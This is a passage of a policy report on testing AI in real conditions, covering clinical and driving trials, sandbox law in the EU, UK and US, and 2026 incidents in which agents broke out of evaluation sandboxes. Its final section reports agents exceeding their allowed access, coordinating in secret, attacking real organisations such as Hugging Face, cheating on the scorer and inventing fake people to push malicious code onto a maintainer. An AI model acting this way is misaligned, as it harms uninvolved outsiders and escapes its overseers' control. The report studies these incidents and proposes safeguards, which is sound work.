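In both of those trials, people had to ask the AI for help. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that offers help unprompted. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of each visit in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they continue, but they make every decision themselves. Unlike an agent that acts alone, the tool can harm a patient only if a clinician follows bad advice.

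*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the AI tool with colleagues in the same clinics who did not, and allocation was effectively random. The study covered 106 clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its breakdown add up to 39,579.

Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. When an AI model did the rating, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a study that relied on automated grading would have reported a larger benefit.

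It is less clear that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Blind rating guards against some of the bias this could cause, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

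Live use revealed two problems that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers came too slowly to be useful, and engineers had to rebuild part of it. Clinicians also ignored many of its warnings. Penda could measure this because the tool also ran silently during visits with clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, like the shadow run that Srivastava proposes for refunds. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer of the flagged problems uncorrected than clinicians who didn't. Penda then coached its staff, appointed an advocate for the tool in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and they began to act on more of the alerts. The reduction in errors therefore came from the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that bought only the software should expect a smaller one.

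### Driving

A driverless car acts on its own decisions instead of advising a user, and its mistakes can kill people who never agreed to take part in a trial. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they matched it, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate that low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

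Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe enough by test-driving them before release. They wanted other testing methods, and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They now cover millions of miles a week, so they have almost certainly passed 275 million since. That threshold depends on the death rate, and would be about 267 million at the 2015 rate of 1.12, which RAND used in later testimony.

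Passing that distance does not establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and any death raises the number of miles required. It is also based on the death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths statistically, and it groups them with serious injuries.

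The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58). The reduction was 82% for crashes causing any injury.

These are the company's own figures, although others have examined the method. A scientific journal published the *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. Studies of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions.

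The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

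Even this check depends on mileage figures from Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. IIHS could count 50 comparable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but could not calculate a crash rate. A regulator that permits trials on public roads should require companies to report both crashes and mileage.

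The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the cities in the comparison has much snow. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

Cruise's record shows why crash counts aren't enough. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said the company had misrepresented its cars' safety and had not shown them footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false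 report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

Driving more miles would have been a slow way to find that fault, because it appeared only after an unusual collision. Engineers could have staged such a collision on a closed track with a dummy, just as they can trigger a sensor failure in a flight simulator. Once the fault appeared on the road, officials needed the car's recordings, because the company had a strong interest in how officials understood the crash.

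### Comparing the four cases

| Trial | Forecast or benchmark | Result in the field | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, software | Developers expected to take 24% less time | They took 19% more | Within eight months METR thought newer tools probably saved time |
| Hong and colleagues, biology | Experts expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without | 5.2% and 6.6% did | Two new models arrived during the trial |
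| Korom and colleagues, medicine | Models often beat doctors on written cases | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors; no clear effect on recovery | OpenAI had released stronger models by the time of the report |
| Waymo, driving | Human drivers in the same areas | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | The total combines many versions of the software |

The field results were most disappointing where people had to know what to ask for and how to judge the answer. Penda had the same difficulty with an early version of its tool, which clinicians had to press a button to consult. They did so in only about 60% of visits. A benchmark that tests the model alone cannot detect this problem, and a model that scores higher may not solve it.

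Self-driving cars are the case in which field results were better than early evidence could establish. In 2016 Google's cars had driven too few miles to show whether they injured fewer people than human drivers did. Ten years later, the record shows that they injure far fewer. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would accumulate enough miles before release. The evidence came from staged deployment, in which the cars drove most of their miles while carrying customers.

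These four cases show that laboratory tests can err in either direction, so a regulator cannot just discount every benchmark score by a fixed amount. Four cases are too few to show how often laboratory tests mislead, especially since researchers are more likely to run a field trial where they doubt the laboratory result.

### When the model changes before the trial reports

AI developers replace models within months, sometimes during a trial, whereas an airliner may stay in service for decades with few major changes. Participants in the biology trial had access to GPT-5 for only the last 12 of their 39 sessions, and to another new model for only the last five. Letting them use the new models kept the trial closer to real life, but the result reflects a mixture of models and cannot show what effect GPT-5 would have had if it had been available from the start.

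How long a trial's result stays valid depends on what the trial tested. A biology trial may show that a model is too weak to help someone do harm, but a stronger model can overturn that result, so it needs an expiry date. A finding that a tool is useless can also go out of date, but relying on it for too long wastes money rather than endangering lives. Results about people may last longer, because a new model would not obviously fix the problems they reveal. In METR's trial, developers misjudged their own speed, and at Penda, clinicians ignored good advice until someone coached them.

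One answer is to run trials faster. METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay so that people will accept working without AI. But short trials can mislead. After one month, Penda's tool would have looked nearly useless, and in the biology trial the AI group had more confidence in the models in the second week than in the eighth. It may be better to shorten the wait for results afterwards. Hong and colleagues finished their eight-week trial in August 2025 and published almost six months later, in February 2026. A funder could require preliminary results within a month of a trial's end and let the full paper follow.

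METR is also looking for methods that need no new trial, such as using software to analyse the transcripts of coding agents at work (METR, 2026). This could keep pace with new models, but like the surveys, it would have no randomly chosen comparison group. It is suited to detecting a sudden change that would justify a proper trial.

Another answer is to test every update. Waymo says it checks each new version of its software against fixed criteria before release, mostly by methods other than counting crashes. The road record has too few miles per version to show whether each one is safer than human drivers. If, for illustration, the 271.3 million miles were divided equally among 20 versions, each would have driven about 13.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had nearly three serious crashes over that distance. Even if a version had none, its record would fall just short of showing,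 with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers.

Waymo therefore treats its road record as evidence about its procedure for approving versions. If the versions that passed the checks have rarely crashed, the checks are probably good, and a new version that passes them deserves some trust. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital or a laboratory. Penda, which built its tool so that it could swap models, could run a new model silently on real visits before letting clinicians see its advice. This would test the advice at low cost, but not whether clinicians would follow it. However, a procedure's record covers only the systems that have gone through it. A model that can do something its predecessors could not may fail in a way the checks were not designed to catch, so a regulator should require a new field trial when a model gains an ability relevant to the danger, even if it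 passes the usual checks.

Funders should pay early for measurements of work done without AI, whichever approach they choose. METR's second trial ran into trouble because developers had come to depend on the tools within a year. Once nobody is willing to work without AI, later trials can still compare a new model with an old one but can no longer measure how much difference AI makes overall.

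## Rules and public money for testing AI in real conditions

No law required METR, Penda Health or the biology researchers to run their field trials. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, the rules on testing AI in real conditions mostly set out when a developer may run a trial, and rarely require one.

### What the EU's AI Act permits

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III). Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Developers can test these systems on real people before meeting those duties, either inside or outside a regulatory sandbox.

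Articles 57 to 59 of the Act cover sandboxes, in which a national authority and a developer agree on a plan for a trial. The authority gives advice during the trial and afterwards writes a report that the developer can use as evidence of compliance. It can stop the trial if a serious risk emerges that nobody can reduce. Developers who follow the plan and the advice in good faith will not face administrative fines. This protection has limited value because most of the Act's duties apply only once a product is on the market, after the sandbox trial, so the main benefit to developers is the authority's advice.

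Outside a sandbox, Article 60 permits a test only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer writes a testing plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.
2. The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
3. The developer registers the test in an EU database. Tests of police, migration and border systems go into a section that the public cannot see.
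4. The developer has a base or a legal representative in the EU.
5. Any test data that leave the EU have proper legal safeguards.
6. The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
7. People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability have suitable protection.
8. Any organisation that tries out the system with the developer receives full information and signs an agreement on who is responsible for what.
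9. The people taking part give informed consent. Police tests are exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete the data afterwards.
10. Qualified people with enough training and authority oversee the test.
11. People can reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

Under Article 61, consent requires that participants receive clear information before the test about its nature, aims and any inconvenience it may cause them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*). They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning, and the developer remains liable for any damage.

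The last condition does the most to limit harm from a failed test. A firm can test software that ranks job applicants as long as a person can overrule the ranking and call back a rejected applicant. The approval rule is weaker, because an understaffed authority could approve a dangerous test by not reviewing the application. The time limit would be long enough for most of the trials in the last section, including Penda's four-month trial, but too short to find harms that develop slowly. The World Bank studied 73 sandboxes for financial technology and found that more than two-thirds ran tests for at least a year.

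These conditions protect participants but do little to make a test informative. Article 60 sets no minimum number of users and does not require a comparison group, without which the biology trial's results would have looked alarming. The developer must tell the authority how the test ended but does not have to publish the results.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the AI Act from July 27, 2026. The new testing provisions apply from August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

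| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes | Every member state had to have one running by August 2, 2026 | The deadline is August 2, 2027 |
| EU-wide sandbox | The Act provided only for one serving EU institutions | The EU's AI Office may open one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies |
| Real-world tests inside a sandbox | Lawyers disagreed about whether they needed two separate plans | The sandbox plan includes the testing plan |
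| Tests under Article 60 | Only for the uses in Annex III | Also for AI in products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices |
| Cars, trains, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I | The Act offered no route for testing outside a sandbox | Member states may permit tests under a new Article 60a |

A member state that wants to use the new route must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the European Commission. *Article 60a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is stricter than Article 60 in one respect, because the developer and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. But it leaves out Article 60's requirements for registration in the EU database and for people to be able to reverse the system's decisions. The second omission is understandable, since a car's decision to brake too late can't be reversed,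 but it removes the Act's best protection where a mistake is most likely to kill someone. The framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and national governments can add the missing conditions.

The Omnibus also weakened the incentive to enter a sandbox. Its most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, companies need less help complying.

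Neither version of the Act requires developers to test a system in real conditions. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, but they may do all of this in a laboratory. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, but do not have to run field trials. Governments must set up sandboxes, but companies do not have to use them. EU requirements for trials with people come from rules for particular products. The medical device rules, for example, generally require clinical investigations of implants and of devices in the highest risk class.

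The European Commission has to set common rules on who may enter a sandbox, how to apply and how to leave, as its *Article 58* explains. These rules were late, and the Commission had still not adopted them by April 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor was commenting on a draft as recently as March (EDPS (2026)). That draft would give small companies free entry and let authorities charge larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some countries may fund their sandboxes better than others and that developers may choose the least strict one.

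### The UK's two growth labs

The British government wants the power to suspend a law for the length of a trial, a power that the EU's sandboxes mostly lack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed this in October 2025 in a call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025). According to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, each participant would hold a licence that sets out permitted activities, risk thresholds and reporting duties, and the Lab could stop a pilot immediately. In the UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, ministers promised not to waive consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property rights.

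The Lab that the government launched in June 2026 has no such power. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes a service in which four regulators help firms work within the existing rules. Taking part does not count as approval.

The power to suspend laws depends on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the speech contained no dedicated AI bill. Trials under the new powers could cover medicines, autonomous ships and defence technology as well as AI, according to a government briefing that Pinsent Masons quotes. In July, guidance for businesses still said the government "will seek" these powers. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) says ministers could make the legal change permanent if a test showed that an approach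 was safe and effective.

### Exemptions and compulsory trials in the United States

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply to the White House science office for exemptions from federal regulations. Applicants would have to explain how they would limit risks to health, safety and consumers. An exemption would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Since developers replace AI models within months, an exemption that long would in practice change the law.

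Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can already relax state rules for an individual company for 12 months, with one possible extension. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections, strong painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system may renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

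By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the system makes a mistake in fewer than 1 in 83 renewals. This would expose a system that is often wrong, but one that makes a dangerous mistake once per 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of getting through all 250 without one, and would then make about 100 such mistakes in its next 100,000 renewals. Pooling ten classes of drugs would lower the limit to about 1 in 830, but only if the system were equally reliable in all of them, which the separate thresholds are meant to check. Doctors therefore need to keep reviewing a sample after the system has passed. The pilot also limits the harm by renewing only drugs that a human prescriber has already chosen.

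The American military normally requires field trials. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally tested new aircraft in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its specifications. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use it try to carry out missions in conditions as close to combat as possible. An aircraft that fails goes back to the engineers, and the Air Force clears it for use only after it passes.

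The report concluded that this sequence fails for AI, because a system in use will meet conditions missing from its training data, and its developers will have to keep retraining and retesting it. It found that the Air Force had no standard process for doing so. It also called for aircraft to record what their AI systems perceive, so that engineers can study a failure and train the next version on it. A law that required only one trial before deployment would have the same weakness as the Air Force's sequence. A law requiring trials should also require recording equipment, since adding it later may mean redesigning the product.

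### Who pays for field tests

Governments spend much more on testing AI in general than on testing it in use. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme called ARIA, which examines AI applications in three ways. Testers measure what the application can do, other people try to make it misbehave, and ordinary users carry out tasks with it, which NIST calls field testing. In one pilot task, the application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, as a harmless stand-in for guarding confidential information. This cheaply reproduces the relevant feature of a risk. However, volunteers have little reason to try hard to extract a programme's ending, so the test may make an application look more secure than it would be against a determined thief.

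Since 2023, the EU and its member states have committed more than €220 million over five years to four networks of sites for testing AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. A small company can use them to try its product in a hospital or on a farm without finding one itself.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for testing and research in general, not specifically for field trials. A separate £60 million for cyber defence includes a £25 million fund for British companies and money for preparatory work on a sandbox for AI agents that protect computer networks.

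METR paid the developers in its first software trial about $74,000 in total. At that rate, 1% of the £120 million budget would cover participants' pay in about 20 trials, though not the researchers' salaries. A government that wants field trials should reserve money for them, because an institute that has to report on every new model will tend to choose tests that finish in days.

### Whether sandboxes work

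The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance and concerns investment. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 where new firms could try products on a limited number of customers. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The regulator may have picked firms that would have done well anyway, so the researchers also compared firms in early groups with those admitted later, and the result held. They think the sandbox reassured investors about both the firms and the rules.

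Investors want to know whether a product will sell and whether regulators will allow it, so a 15% rise in funding doesn't show that customers lost less money or suffered less harm. If investors treat admission to a sandbox as official approval, the sandbox could draw money to products that nobody has shown to be safe.

Some evidence suggests that regulators learn how to write rules from sandboxes. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies test mobile money under relaxed rules and close supervision. The experiment led to formal guidelines on electronic money five years later.

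There is much less evidence on safety. To produce it, a regulator would have to compare complaints, injuries or losses per user between products that went through a sandbox and similar products that did not. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery, which would create a fair comparison group at almost no cost. Even then, results from finance might not apply to AI in medicine or transport, where a mistake can kill someone rather than cause a loss that a bank can refund.

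### The dispute over waiving rules

Supporters say that some facts emerge only in use, and the field trials in the last section support this. A document review would not have revealed that Penda's clinicians would ignore good advice. Supporters also argue that old rules can forbid the trials that would show whether those rules are still needed. Oliver Plunkett, who runs the uncrewed-boat operator Ocean Infinity, says that regulation has moved more slowly than the technology. In the Department for Business and Trade's *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*, he asks for a quick and practical way to prove such vessels safe at sea. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but regulators would need to allow some trials to find out whether he is right.

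Critics object most strongly to waiving protections. The consumer group Which? (2025) welcomed the British government's list of rules that no trial could suspend, but wanted to add data protection, privacy and protection against discrimination. Researchers at Responsible AI UK asked for safety standards to stay intact wherever harm could be irreversible, and for the people most affected to help design the trials. In practice, it is hard to separate protections from obstacles to testing. A rule that a ship must carry a crew, for example, is both a safety rule and an obstacle to testing crewless ships. It is more useful to ask whether the trial replaces the protection with another that works at least as well, such as an escort vessel.

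Sandboxes can also favour the firms that get in. If Cornelli and colleagues are right that admission helps a company raise money, rejected rivals miss out on that help. Regulators can reduce this unfairness by publishing their entry criteria and the trial results, so that competitors can use the results too. Officials who work closely with a firm may also come to see the trial as their own project and become reluctant to stop it. A regulator can guard against this by having the results judged by people who did not approve the trial.

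The remaining complaint is that trials shift risk onto the people exposed to them while the company keeps the profit. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth* supports sandboxes, but its chair, Baroness Hayter, says the government must decide how much risk the public should bear. That seems right, since regulators told to promote growth but given no limit on risk will be blamed whatever they decide. ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab* also cautions that a product that looks safe in a sandbox may not be safe outside it.

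### Consent, liability, data and stopping

Consent protects people who know about a trial and can refuse to take part, as Utah's patients can by asking a doctor to renew their prescriptions instead. The AI Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, whom it defines as people who participate. This does not clearly include a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car. The outsiders harmed by trials of AI agents in 2026 had not consented. Where consent is impossible, the regulator has to limit the risk to bystanders, announce where and when the trial will happen, and give people somewhere to complain. Requiring consent can distort results, because people who distrust a system stay out. The developer should therefore report how many people refused and how they differed from those who took part.

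Both routes in the AI Act leave the developer liable for damage. Some lawyers argue that this will discourage companies from entering sandboxes. Compulsory insurance is a better answer than removing liability, which would leave injured people to bear the cost. Doctronic took out malpractice cover for its system, and an insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has its own reason to examine the plan. The regulator can also require payment without proof of fault, since a patient would struggle to show why an AI system made an error. A trial that could cause more damage than any policy would cover should be smaller or take place in a different setting.

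As the Cruise crash showed, the regulator should see the raw data, including recordings of failures. Under the AI Act, the public sees a sandbox's final report on a trial only if the developer agrees. A public funder can insist on more, as NASA did with Deep Space 1. It can require the developer to publish the number of users, the failures and any changes to the system during the trial, while keeping personal data and source code private.

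The plan should include an end date, a cap on users, and a list of incidents that would stop the trial immediately. The hardest choice is what to do when the trial ends, because by then the company has customers and investors who would lose if the exemption ended, and officials may find it easier to extend the trial than to evaluate it. The exemption should therefore expire automatically unless the regulator publishes a decision to continue it and the evidence for that decision.

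## Keeping a trial of AI agents from causing harm

An expiry date limits how long a trial lasts, but an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can harm outsiders within days. During tests in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

All of these were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. Laboratories run them before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. They usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out the most the model can do. The agents work in sandboxes, which are unrelated to regulatory sandboxes. They are isolated computers that should keep the agents' actions from affecting anything else.

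### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when agents got stuck, they found a way to leave one another messages and then a way onto the internet, although each was supposed to work alone and offline. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

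OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about the program that scored the test. Many had already obtained the hidden code by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

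OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and security staff repaired it without understanding what the messages meant. The tests then resumed. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

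Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard they had already been cancelled.

### Several laboratories, one outside tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a company that tests models for several laboratories. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

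In four of the runs, the invented company that Claude was told to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real website and reached a database containing several hundred rows. In another run, the model Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

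Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but they missed the real domain, which was little known. The same fault affected other clients. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and used login details it found in public records in the other two.

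The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than separate model failures. When competing laboratories hire the same tester, one mistake by that tester can spoil all their trials. A laboratory should therefore require its tester to report any incident to every client using the same environment.

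But the faulty set-up was only partly to blame. In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and made it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the incidents also reflect biased reasoning and recklessness.

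The reruns also cast doubt on the research model's good behaviour, since it carried on with the attack in most of them. Google says Gemini stopped itself in all three of its cases, and gave this as a reason for not announcing them. But a model that stops only half the time would still stop in all three cases one time in eight.

### What ten runs out of 122 can show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found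 no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. The table breaks this down by model and gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
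| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave to each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 25 would have gone wrong at the rate in the table. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The true intervals are therefore wider than those shown.

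The 8% rate applies only to these models in this test, which ran with their filters off, open internet access and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The rate is not an estimate of how often the same models would misbehave for ordinary customers, but anyone planning a similar test should expect trouble within a few dozen runs.

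Incidents at Irregular were much rarer, at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run has about a 1 in 23,500 chance of a break-in, the rate Anthropic first reported, then 10,000 independent runs have a 35% chance of at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a rate below about 1 in 195,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 585,000 clean runs to demonstrate that rate, and those runs would put outsiders at risk. Testers therefore have to limit what an agent can reach, because they cannot establish by trial that an uncontained test is safe.

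### Limited release as a trial

In a limited release, a company gives a few chosen users a finished product with its safeguards on. This is the first step of a staged deployment, but it also works as a trial if the company watches what happens and has already decided what result would stop it from expanding the release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations and reserving the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Safeguards can greatly change a model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test without safeguards can therefore greatly overstate the danger to customers, and a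 trouble-free limited release shows little about what the model would do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

The company also chooses who takes part. If 100 vetted organisations used a model without an incident, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of similar organisations could still have one, and that estimate would not cover criminals. Before widening access, the company should ask whether the next group differs from the last in a way that affects the risk.

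Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests served the purpose of a trial, since a bad result changed the decision before customers depended on the model. After the July break-in, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and did smaller ones first as trials to see how the models behaved.

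### Conditions for a safe trial

The incidents suggest eight conditions for a trial of agents.

**Agreed scope.** The instructions should list the systems the agent may access and the actions it may take. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies even if the set-up is wrong. Such instructions would help with some models more than others. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 ignored fairly strong hints that its target was real.

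**Consent from owners.** The owners of any system that an agent can reach and might attack should agree beforehand. Nobody can get consent from the whole internet, so in practice the organisers have to restrict the agent to systems that they own or whose owners have volunteered. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, only after the event.

**Checking the sandbox.** Somebody should confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each trial, because earlier checks go out of date. Irregular notes that people register new domains all the time, so an invented company name that is safe today may belong to somebody next month. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and inside a second sandbox, and to report any successful escape.

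Organisers should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution, or give the agent credit for reporting that it cannot find one, because impossible tasks seem to push agents towards forbidden methods. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Irregular says that laboratories typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, but a regulator who requires a trial should allow time for these checks.

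**Limits on scale.** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With a smaller first batch, there would have been fewer agents to find one another. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. The danger may therefore grow faster than the number of agents. Organisers can start with a few agents and add more only if those behave as predicted, much as test pilots increase an aircraft's speed in steps. They should also cap how long each agent works, because the agents that drove the July incident had used an exceptional amount of computation on their tasks.

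**Live monitoring.** The people running these tests often learned of an incident long after it had happened.

| Trial | When agents reached outside systems | When the organisers found out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
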